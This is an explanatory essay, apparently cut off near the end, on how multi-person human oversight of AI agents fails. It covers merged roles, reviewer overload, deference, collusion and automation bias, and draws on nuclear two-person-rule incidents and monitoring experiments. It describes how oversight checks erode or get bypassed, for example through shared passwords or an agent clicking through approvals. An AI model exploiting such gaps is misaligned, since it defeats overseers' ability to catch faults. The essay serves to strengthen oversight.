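# How multi-person oversight of AI fails: merged roles, thin staffing, deference and collusion among the human overseers

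## Why more than one overseer, and what can go wrong

In multi-person oversight of AI, more than one person checks what an AI system does, and each of them can stop it. For example, a company's finance department might use an AI agent, a program built on a language model that plans a task and carries it out in many steps by itself. A clerk asks the agent to pay the month's invoices. It matches them to orders and prepares the bank transfers, including one for $80,000 to a supplier whose account number changed last week. The bank releases a transfer that large only after two employees approve it, in this case the clerk and then the finance manager. If the new account belongs to a fraudster, the company has two chances to notice before the money leaves.

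The clerk and the manager are both overseers, people whose job includes checking an AI system's actions or outputs and stopping them if needed. Both must approve the payment before it is made because a later check may come too late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) groups financial transactions with emails to third parties, changes to live databases and the release of code to live systems, and says that review after the fact is not enough where nobody can undo the result and the remaining risk is unacceptable. But a second approval takes time, and no organisation can require one for everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and places human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Double approval therefore tends to be used only at a few high-stakes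 points, where it matters a good deal whether the second approval adds any protection.

### Four arrangements that look alike

Two approvals on a payment can belong to quite different arrangements, each with its own target.

Two-person integrity is a rule that a sensitive act needs two authorised people, each able to notice and stop a wrong act by the other. It mainly guards against malicious insiders, who have legitimate access and want to do harm. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *two-person control* in its glossary, using wording from military sources. The definition requires at least two authorised people to keep material under continuous watch, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures". Both people must therefore be competent. A finance manager who doesn't know what a normal change of supplier account looks like can add a signature, but does not meet NIST's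 standard.

Separation of duties means that different people propose, approve, execute and audit an action. It guards against self-dealing, such as a clerk inventing a supplier and then approving the invoice. In the simplest version, which banks call maker–checker, one employee creates a transaction and another confirms it. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling the documents that AI agents may draw on, requires someone other than the author to approve a version for publication, with no exemption for seniority. The software enforces this when a document's status changes, not on the user's screen, so tampering with the screen doesn't bypass the rule. The design also has an "ungoverned" mode in which an author can publish alone, so the protection applies only if somebody chooses it.

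Human redundancy means having two or more people do the same check so that one catches what another misses. It is meant to catch honest mistakes and doesn't require anyone to distrust a colleague. Its purest form is blind review, in which the second reviewer checks without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion. In the payment example, the manager would look at the invoice and the order before learning what the clerk decided.

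In an outside audit, people who do not belong to the organisation examine its records and conduct. Outsiders are used because everyone inside may share an interest in a good quarter or a quick product launch, and adding more inside reviewers does not remove that interest. The drawback is delay. If the $80,000 transfer goes through in January and an auditor finds it in March, it is too late to stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classes this sort of periodic review as asynchronous, meaning that it changes how a system behaves next time but not the decision already made.

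A company can easily mistake one of these for another. If the manager only confirms that the clerk had authority to pay, the company has separation of duties but no redundancy, because only one person has looked at the account number. If both compare the invoice with the order but either could release the money alone, the company has redundancy but not two-person integrity.

### What a second reviewer adds

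The value of redundancy depends on two quantities. Let m be the share of faults that each reviewer misses. If the reviewers' misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss a share m² of the faults. Usually they do have something to do with each other, because some faults are hard for everybody and because people influence one another. Such correlated errors are mistakes that reviewers make on the same items more often than chance would produce. Let r be the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always miss the same faults. Then the share that both miss is

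m² + r·m(1−m)

The added term is the covariance of the two reviewers' records. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each record has variance m(1−m), and the covariance is r times that.

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of faults, so together they catch 91%, up from 70% for one reviewer. If their misses have a correlation of r = 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, and they catch 80.5%. At r = 1, both miss 0.30, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each reviewer's miss rate is m, the second raises the share of faults caught by (1−r)·m(1−m), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the gain from independent reviewers.

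We can picture r as the share of items on which the second reviewer copies the first, checking the rest independently. This gives the same formula. It also shows why adding reviewers can help less than expected. If every further reviewer copied the first on the same half of the items, the group would still miss at least 15% of all faults however large it grew, because half of the 30% that the first reviewer misses would never get a second check.

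Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have used an equivalent formula for over forty years. It comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) and gives the chance that a second human action fails once an earlier one has failed, which is r + (1−r)m in the notation above. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a fixed value of r. The results for reviewers who each miss 30% are as follows.

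| THERP level of dependence | r | Chance that the second reviewer misses a fault the first missed | Share of faults the pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 30% | 91% |
| Low | 0.05 | 33.5% | about 90% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 40% | 88% |
| High | 0.5 | 65% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% |

Correlated errors weaken a double check proportionally more when the reviewers are good. Two independent people who each miss one fault in a hundred would both miss one in ten thousand. With r = 0.5, they both miss about one in two hundred, which is fifty times as many. An organisation that multiplies two small error rates to show that its double check is nearly perfect has assumed r = 0, and most of the claimed safety comes from that assumption.

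The THERP values are a weak guide to how large r is in practice. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the method's inventors chose the values without a documented basis and recommended that others revise them when data came in. Yang and Park tried to do so with student operators who took a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated degrees of dependence from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on 12 to 16 students, of whom only one or two failed at both actions, so the numbers are rough. They also describe successive actions by one operator, and two people checking the same thing could be more or less dependent than that. Still, the spread supports Yang and Park's conclusion that no single level of dependence fits all cases.

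R. L. Boring, a human-reliability researcher at Idaho National Laboratory, argues that the first of two correlated errors need not cause the second. Shared working conditions can produce both. Two approvers at the end of the same long shift, looking at the same unclear screen, will tend to miss the same faults even if they never speak to each other.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If each reviewer independently blocks 5% of good payments, a rule that requires both approvals blocks 9.75% of them. The extra false alarms give organisations a standing reason to make the second check lighter.

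### Four ways to lose the gain

Role collapse happens when one person, or the system being overseen, ends up holding oversight roles that were meant to be separate. For example, the finance manager goes on holiday and leaves the clerk a password, so the clerk can give both approvals. The log still shows two approvals, but there is now only one real check, and the share of faults caught falls from 91% to 70%. If the clerk then lets the agent click through the approvals, no check remains.

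Many AI agents are designed so that the user is also the overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a user who pursues a goal with the agent's help and must at the same time grant it permissions, judge its accuracy and foresee what its actions might lead to. They recommend that whoever oversees an output not benefit from its approval. Baum and Laux call this double position role duality. They argue that a person whose input the process needs in order to run is an actor inside it, and so has conflicts of interest when overseeing it from outside. They also acknowledge that the person who runs a process knows it well, and that sometimes nobody else could plausibly oversee it. For those cases they suggest an independent overseer at another level, who looks at patterns across many decisions or at compliance with the rules. This restores some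 distance, but such an overseer may well see the $80,000 transfer only after it has been made.

Having too few reviewers for the volume of work is probably a more common problem, and it raises m, the share of faults each reviewer misses. Say the agent now prepares 300 transfers a day, and the clerk and the manager each miss 60% of faults instead of 30%. Even if their misses stay independent, the pair catches 64% of faults, less than the 70% one unhurried reviewer would catch. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government. It is partly caused by approval fatigue, in which a person checks less carefully as the requests increase, until approval becomes a reflex. They propose a ceiling on each reviewer's load. When the queue exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority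 agents or bring in more reviewers.

This failure is hard to see from the outside. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers cannot in practice judge independently because they lack time, evidence, authority or incentive. It notes that when reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, the AI system may be very good or the review may be a formality, and the approval rate cannot distinguish the two. To tell them apart, both papers recommend adding known faults to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, which in effect measures m. If both reviewers received the same planted faults, the overlap in what they missed would also give an estimate of r.

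Deference is adopting another person's judgment in place of one's own check because of that person's rank, record or earlier verdict. It raises r. The manager sees that the clerk has approved the transfer, remembers that the clerk has been right for six years, and approves it too. This requires no bad intent, and may even be sensible for the manager, who has other work and knows the clerk is usually right. But the company counts the manager's approval as new information when it mostly repeats the clerk's. Where several people review in turn and each can see the earlier verdicts, one early mistake can lead the rest to make the same mistake. Social loafing, a related problem, is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. It mainly raises m, because the clerk looks less carefully when the manager will look too.

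In collusion, people who should check each other agree, explicitly or tacitly, to let something pass for their mutual benefit. Unlike deference, collusion needs a shared interest. The supplier may be paying both employees, or both may receive a bonus if the books close on time, so neither wants to hold up a doubtful invoice. On the items the agreement covers, each reviewer's m is 1 and the number of real checks is zero. The two may be as careful as ever on everything else, so their average record looks fine, and planted errors can expose the collusion only if the agreement covers them.

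Deference and collusion can leave identical logs but need different remedies. Blind review works against deference because a manager who cannot see the clerk's verdict cannot defer to it. It does little against two people who agreed beforehand what to approve. To counter collusion, the company needs a reviewer who does not share the colluders' interest. An outside auditor can fill that role, at least while the auditor's income does not depend on pleasing the company.

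### Automation bias

When reviewing an AI's work, a second reviewer can rely too much on the AI as well as on the first reviewer. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking because it is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that people accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and that they are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

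This raises m for a single overseer. For two overseers it very likely raises r too, because both read the same output. If the agent attaches a fluent note explaining that the supplier has changed banks, the note may convince both the clerk and the manager, for the same reason and about the same transfer. Hiding the clerk's verdict from the manager would not help, because the shared influence comes from the agent. A better remedy on Mitchell and colleagues' list is to have each person record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. That takes more time than reading a note and clicking, so the company loses some of the convenience it bought the agent for.

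Long use may make the problem harder to remove. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an AI warning system in intensive care and gradually comes to recognise danger through the system's categories, even when overriding it. They worry about the effect on that one clinician's independence. Two clinicians trained by the same system would presumably share its blind spots, though this is an inference from their example that they did not test.

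### One overseer or a team

Research on human oversight of AI has mostly studied a single overseer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) classifies most existing work as either controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks or largely conceptual papers, and finds that empirical research is only beginning to explore how people oversee AI systems in real settings. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the singular, discussing the role of "a human oversight person". Baum and Laux's formal definition likewise describes one human who is prepared and placed to monitor a process and to intervene where that would substantially reduce risk. Mitchell and colleagues' long list of remedies briefly mentions having a second person review consequential actions. It also includes shifts, which divide a long task among several people so that each can rest.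 Shifts should lower m by replacing a tired overseer with a fresh one, but two people still do not check the same action.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent treatment of oversight teams. It defines oversight as the work of "one or more people", often spread across an organisation, and argues for at least three layers. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The three look at different evidence for different faults, which should help to keep r low, but also means that the designer and the officer can't replace a second radiologist on a particular scan.

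Gaube and colleagues' framework assigns roles rather than individuals and expressly lets one person fill several, so it does not by itself prevent roles from being merged. It does make organisations write down who does what, including whether an individual or a team carries out the oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring process, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions and better accountability mechanisms. The exercise did not measure how often two such overseers would let the same bad decision through.

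## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US Air Force applies a strict form of two-person integrity to nuclear weapons. Official inquiries have described in detail two occasions when personnel working under this system stopped checking one another.

### How the rule works

The U.S. Air Force (2020) calls its rule the two-person concept. The rule is meant to minimise and detect opportunities for a lone person to do something incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. A commander authorises each member of a pair. A supervisor then confirms that the person is certified under the Air Force's reliability screening programme, knows the task's safety requirements, can promptly detect a wrong act, has completed nuclear safety training and has been assigned the task. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a pair.

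Like NIST's definition, the rule requires each member to be competent as well as present, since an untrained companion would not know that a cable should have stayed loose. Each member must also stop any wrong procedure they notice at once and report it to a supervisor. The pair keeps watch until they have secured the weapon or authorised people relieve them.

A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone with a weapon or critical component. An electrician who isn't qualified to be half of a pair may enter to do a repair, but only with a full pair as escort, so the job takes three people. The guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the partner of somebody inside. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has had an opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing. A person may briefly lose sight of a colleague who has no such opportunity, for example in a lavatory with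 no access to the weapon.

When no pair is watching a critical component, locks can enforce part of the two-person rule. One approved method is a concrete vault with two padlocks on every entrance, where no individual can open both. A single lock that needs two combinations is also acceptable, as long as nobody can get in alone. Motion and door detectors report to a staffed post elsewhere. During some maintenance at missile launch centres, the Air Force likewise splits the combinations of two locks between people and forbids anyone to learn both.

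The launch procedure for Minuteman missiles works in a similar way. When an order arrives, the two officers on duty must agree that it is genuine by comparing it with a code in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. Each officer also has one of two launch keys, which they must turn together. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. A crew in a second launch centre must do the same before a launch can happen. The President can still order a launch without anybody else's approval, because the crews judge only whether the order is genuine and not whether it is wise.

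### Minot, 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and nobody on board knew it. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the bases after replacing their warheads with inert payloads. The bomber carried two pylons, the frames that attach missiles to a wing, with six missiles on each. The missiles on one pylon still had their nuclear warheads.

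The Air Force's official inquiry, Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, traced the mistake to scheduling. After officers had signed a weekly schedule, maintenance staff replaced one pylon, G2203, with another. They updated the detailed job list but not the slides that section chiefs used in meetings. G2203 stayed on the slides, and a week later it was on the wing's formal schedule too, although nobody had removed its warheads. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the pylons were swapped because parts in the other pylon's missiles were closer to expiry.

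Several people could still have caught the error by shining a flashlight through a small window in each missile and reading the label on the payload. Others could have looked up the payload. The table combines the two inquiries' accounts.

| Required check | What happened | Whom or what people relied on |
|---|---|---|
| The crew that opens the shelter identifies every payload before other work starts | G2203 left the shelter after 22 minutes, though the check should take about 45 | By his own account, one member asked a colleague whether G2203 was "good to go" and accepted the answer |
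| The tow crew identifies the payload before connecting the trailer | Neither driver did so | The opening crew's check, and a belief that the load was inert |
| The munitions control centre confirms the pylon's status before allowing transport | The controller gave permission without consulting the tracking software | Local practice; the controller's supervisor had never trained controllers to look |
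| The crew chief at the aircraft verifies the payloads before accepting them | No proper verification took place | Apparently the earlier checks |
| The radar navigator checks every missile on both pylons | The navigator checked one missile, on the correctly prepared pylon | Training and a squadron habit of spot checks |

While the crew was at the shelters, a maintenance chief also warned a handling supervisor by telephone that G2203 had never been through her shop and was not ready. The supervisor didn't find it on the schedule he opened, so he called the crew, who told him that he had the wrong schedule and that their shop chief had written G2203 on a whiteboard. He checked another schedule and the whiteboard, was satisfied, and didn't call her back. But the shop chief had copied the whiteboard from notes taken at a meeting that used the uncorrected slides. The supervisor had consulted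 several records with the same mistake and overruled the one person with independent knowledge. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if he had called her back.

If five independent checks each miss 10% of faults, all five together miss one in 100,000. The checks at Minot were far from independent, because everyone started from the belief that the missiles were inert and most assumed that somebody else had confirmed it. Raaberg summed up the scheduling failure as "too much trust and no verification". The team in the shelter failed to look even though several people were there together, so the error did not require anyone to be alone with a weapon. The load crew at the aircraft did its own check correctly, but its instructions were to check whether each missile was in its safe setting, not what the missile contained.

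The receiving crew at Barksdale found the warheads that evening by following the procedure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017), an airman shone a flashlight through the window and called a supervisor. By then, about 35 hours had passed since G2203 left its shelter, and the bomber had been parked at Barksdale for about nine hours without a special guard.

### Malmstrom, 2014

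In early 2014 the Air Force found that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing test answers by phone. These officers serve in the two-person crews that hold the launch keys. According to PBS, the exams tested how well they handled "emergency war orders", the messages that govern targeting and launch. The cheating made the exam scores weaker evidence that each officer could detect a partner's mistake.

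Stars and Stripes' *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* reported that the investigation implicated about half of the base's roughly 200 launch officers. Investigators had substantiated 82 cases, dropped nine for lack of credible evidence and left nine open. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives a slightly different total of 79 and divides it by conduct:

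| Conduct | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Both sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew of the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |

When the Air Force had identified only 34 officers, Air Force Global Strike Command stated that none of them had told their leaders about the cheating. Investigators acknowledged in their report that the cheating might have stayed hidden without an unrelated drug inquiry, according to Newstalk KGVO. Dozens of people who could have exposed the cheating kept quiet, which makes the failure closer to collusion than to carelessness.

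The report put much of the blame on incentives. In passages quoted by the Observer-Reporter, it described leaders who pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" acts that would "take care of" crew members who might fall short. An officer who shared answers protected a colleague's career, and the unit's perfect record pleased its commanders. The operations group ran both the three missile squadrons and the unit that tested their crews. This arrangement probably left few people at the base with much to gain from discovering a low score. The Air Force removed nine commanders and let the colonel in charge of the wing resign, but punished nobody above the wing.

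The cheating at Malmstrom is weaker evidence about how crews would behave with a real weapon, because an officer who would send a friend a test answer might still refuse to help that friend with an unauthorised launch. But it does show that loyalty between colleagues can keep wrongdoing hidden, even in a force whose members have an explicit duty to report one another's errors.

### Sagan's argument against adding guards

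After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could reduce security through three mechanisms.

One is common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats every supposedly separate protection. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of an airliner whose three hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Among guards, the single event could be a traitor disabling the others, and adding guards raises the chance of hiring a traitor. Another is shirking, or social loafing. Norman suspects that it is part of why more than 100 reviewers missed an upside-down switch installation on NASA's Genesis spacecraft, though he offers no direct evidence. A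 third is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a system seems safer, as when drivers go faster because they are wearing seat belts.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a small model. One guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n guards succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p = 0.90 − 0.15n is the effectiveness of each guard. A second guard raises this chance from 75% to 84%, but a third lowers it slightly. Five guards do worse than one, and with six the chance is zero.

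Bunn (2004), a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that these results depend heavily on the assumed form of shirking. He replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each new guard cuts everyone's effectiveness to 85% or 95% of its previous level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

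| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that effectiveness falls to zero at six guards. Effectiveness might even rise at first as guards are added, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. Nobody has published data on how effectiveness actually changes with the number of guards. Bunn suggests collecting some from mock attacks, but guards know when those exercises are under way and may shirk less than usual. Laboratory experiments have tested for shirking among people who monitor a machine together, but that job is rather different from guarding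 a site.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Common-cause failure made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made that fall worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause such a fall, but it left the system more exposed to a common-cause failure. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is coherent under the chosen assumptions, but not how strong the effects are at a real site.

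Minot fits part of Sagan's account, since people skipped checks they thought others had done. But the inquiries had no base with fewer checks to compare it with, so they do not show that a shorter chain would have caught the warheads.

### The lone insider

Sagan's argument applies less well to the two-person rule's main purpose. In his traitor example, one bad guard can defeat the whole force, so every recruit adds risk. Under a two-person rule, the second person can intervene if the first turns out to be bad. Bunn makes the related point that a small guard force may have too few people to pair up on critical jobs.

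A rough calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose one employee in a thousand would misuse a weapon if alone with it, and an honest partner would always notice and stop the attempt. If the Air Force paired people at random, both members would be willing in one pair in a million. If willingness had a correlation of 0.01 within pairs, perhaps because friends ask to work together, the formula for correlated errors gives about one pair in 91,000. That is eleven times as many, but still far fewer than the one in a thousand who would misuse a weapon if alone.

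Bunn and Sagan found in 2014 that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances were known. None of those thefts involved complete weapons, and the finding doesn't measure how often a second person prevented a theft.

No lone insider is publicly known to have launched or detonated a US nuclear weapon. This good record can't be credited to the two-person rule alone, because personnel screening, coded locks on the weapons and armed guards also help prevent unauthorized use, and nobody knows how many people would have tried. Sagan's verdict on the Cold War, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, was that the military had controlled its weapons less successfully than people knew but more successfully than they should have expected.

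Minot also exposed a gap in the protection against lone insiders. People enforce the rule only around objects they believe to be nuclear weapons, so while the bomber stood at Barksdale without a special guard, someone with ordinary access to the flight line could presumably have approached it alone.

### Competence, physical enforcement and motive

A second person is useful only if both members of the pair know what a correct check involves. When the Defense Science Board questioned other crews after Minot, it found that some did not take "verify" in their checklists to mean a physical inspection. Barksdale had also sent a minimum crew on the flight, so two weapons-qualified navigators could not inspect the missiles together. In June 2007, a two-person handling crew at Minot had already failed a surprise test of the same shelter procedures, and the sergeant on that crew was on the team that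 moved G2203 two months later.

Physical enforcement matters because people under time pressure tend to skip any step they can. Norman argues that dedicated workers are especially likely to defeat safeguards that slow their work, for instance by propping open a locked door. Over several years, the bomber crews had likewise begun connecting trailers before the payload check was finished, and had replaced the placards and orange cones around inert missiles with a sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signature and a serial-number check each time bomber weapons changed hands, though it kept both for the warheads of land-based missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back the signatures and storing nuclear and inert missiles in separate buildings. Separate storage would be more robust, because a tired crew can sign a form without checking the missile but is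 much less likely to pick up a nuclear missile by mistake if it is kept in a different building.

Locks and separate keys do little if both people want the same wrong outcome. Each key at Malmstrom still needed its own officer, but many of those officers shared an interest in hiding one another's weaknesses. AI companies that require two people to approve access to a model's weights, the files that contain a trained model, face the same problem if both approvers report to a manager who wants the request approved. Choosing the second approver from another chain of command would help, if that person knows enough about the work to recognise a bad request.

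## Experiments with two people monitoring one automated system

Sagan had to assume how much less each guard does when others share the job. Psychologists can measure something similar in a laboratory by having either one person or a pair monitor an automated system, then counting what they check and what they miss. They had reason to expect less effort from people in pairs, since earlier research found that people pull a rope less hard and clap more quietly in a group than alone. But people also often do simple, familiar tasks better when others are present, and some work harder to make up for a weak partner.

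The experiments cover two arrangements. In parallel redundancy, two people watch the same system at the same time, as two pilots do with an autopilot. In sequential redundancy, one person checks after the other, as the clerk and the finance manager do with a payment.

### Crews in a flight simulator

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether adding a second person protects against automation bias and found no sign that it does. Pairs and individuals were equally likely to miss a problem that the automation failed to announce (an omission error) and equally likely to follow a wrong instruction from it (a commission error).

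Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students flew four simulated flights, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events, but it did not announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. On average they still missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

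A miss rate of 1.85 in six is about 31%. Two people who missed events independently at that rate would both miss fewer than 10%, or about 0.6 of the six events. There are several possible reasons why the pairs did not come close to this:

- Each partner may have looked at the gauges less because the other was there.
- Both may have looked as often as a lone student but relied on the same aid.
- The co-pilot may have noticed problems without getting the pilot to act, since only the pilot could press the buttons.
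- The co-pilot may have been too busy, having also received 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The experiment could not separate these explanations because Skitka recorded how the crews responded to events but not how often each person looked at the instruments. A companion study at NASA used pilots, but all of them flew in two-person crews, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped.

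Skitka also tried other remedies, none of which reduced omission errors. Students who learned about omission and commission errors in training did follow fewer wrong instructions, averaging 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one.

### The simulated chemical plant

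In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), psychologists at Technische Universität Berlin, recorded participants' checking behaviour. They seated 36 people, all but one of them students, at computers that simulated the control room of a chemical plant. Each participant had three jobs at once. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves in the right sequence to change the coolant, and monitored an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers.

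For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis such as "temperature high" and the action it was about to take. A full check meant clicking on two readings and comparing the raw data with the diagnosis. If a participant did not start checking within five seconds, the chamber disappeared. The session had 144 of these monitoring trials and lasted about 48 minutes. The researchers described the automation as reliable but imperfect, but it never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many faults they caught.

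The researchers told some participants that they were working alone. They introduced the others to a partner and said that the partner would monitor the same system from the next desk, behind a partition. They also said that only the pair's joint result would count, and that a check by either partner would earn credit for both. Each person actually did the whole task separately, and the researchers combined the partners' records afterwards.

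The table gives the average results, along with two calculations from them that assume independent checkers.

| Who was checking | Trials fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person who believed a partner was also checking | 85 |
| A pair, counting each trial that either partner checked | 125 |
| Calculated: two independent people, each with a lone person's effort | 137 |
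| Calculated: two independent people, each with the reduced effort | 119 |

The figure of 137 assumes that two people choose independently which trials to skip. A person working alone skipped about 22% of trials, so two such people would both skip 0.22 × 0.22, or just under 5%, which is about 7 of the 144 trials. That leaves 137 trials that at least one of them would not skip. In the real pairs, both people skipped 19 trials.

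Reduced effort explains this shortfall. Believing that they had a partner lowered the share of trials each person checked from 78% to 59%, a larger drop than the 15 points Sagan assumed for a second guard. The pairs covered slightly more trials than the 119 calculated for independent people with this reduced effort, whereas they would have covered fewer if partners had tended to check the same trials. In the notation used earlier, the reduced effort raised m, and there is no sign that r was above zero.

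Cymek and colleagues concluded that social loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. That reads too much into a small experiment. If the two groups were equal in size, there were only nine pairs, which is few enough to easily miss a real difference. If the results are taken at face value, the pairs gained 13 trials over a lone person, about half of the 25 that independent checkers with undiminished effort would have gained.

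More worryingly, the pairs' lead nearly vanished over the session. They were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes, but after that, people working alone checked a little more as they gained practice, and people with partners checked a little less. The session lasted 48 minutes, much less than an overseer's working day, so the experiment can't show whether the decline would have continued.

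People with partners reported about as much motivation as people working alone, so asking them how hard they were trying would probably not have revealed their lower effort. One explanation is that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own contribution to matter. One diligent person could check nearly every chamber, so a partner's check seemed unnecessary.

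### Individual feedback as a remedy

If people loaf because nobody can tell who did what, assessing each person separately should help. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found some support for this in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. People with partners checked the automation less and were more likely to miss its unexpected failures, but the effect was smaller among those who expected feedback on their own performance afterwards.

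*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) then tested in two experiments whether expecting individual feedback improves monitoring in pairs. Some participants worked alone, some had a partner and expected only the team to be assessed, and some had a partner but expected individual feedback at the end. When partners expected only a team assessment, each found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When they expected individual feedback, each did about as well as people working alone, and the pair together did better than one person.

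Two people can find more failures than one even if each finds 25% fewer than they would alone. Suppose a lone person finds a share c of the failures, and each partner in a pair independently finds 0.75c. The pair then finds 1 − (1 − 0.75c)², which is more than c as long as c is below about 89%. For example, the pair finds 61% if a lone person finds 50%, but only 92% if a lone person finds 95%. Loafing is therefore most damaging on easy checks that one careful person could do almost perfectly, which are also the checks where a partner's work is most likely to seem unnecessary.

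Individual feedback needs no extra staff, but it needs information that many approval systems don't collect. The plant software recorded every reading that a participant opened, whereas a payment log usually shows that the manager clicked "approve", not whether they opened the invoice. Inserting deliberate faults and recording who catches them could provide a score for each person. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert to very rare threats, and could use the same images to measure each screener's performance.

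Merely telling people they are accountable may do less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how accountable pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits were for their work in a set of flight scenarios, and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found that link only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check more anyway.

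### Checking one after the other

In sequential redundancy, the second checker may know what the first decided. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied people who checked documents for errors. Those who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, while those who followed a less reliable checker did not. Bertović, who studies the inspection of industrial materials, told some participants that a highly experienced colleague had already examined the same ultrasound images of a copper component. The colleague had found only 66% of the flaws. These participants found as many flaws as others who had heard nothing about the colleague's experience. They seem to have been influenced more by the errors they saw than by the colleague's reputation.

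Cymek and Manzey used the chemical plant setting again in 2022, in two experiments where two people did a quality-control task one after the other, alongside two other jobs. When the second checker could not see the first checker's ratings, neither reduced their effort. Second checkers who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner verified much less and missed more of the defects that the partner had overlooked. They did not put the time saved into their other work. Even so, pairs in both experiments found more defects than people working alone.

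Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gave participants no competing tasks. They searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. They moved the mouse to sharpen a small area at a time, so Cymek could record where they looked and for how long. Only one image in ten contained an E, and many contained the letter F as a distraction.

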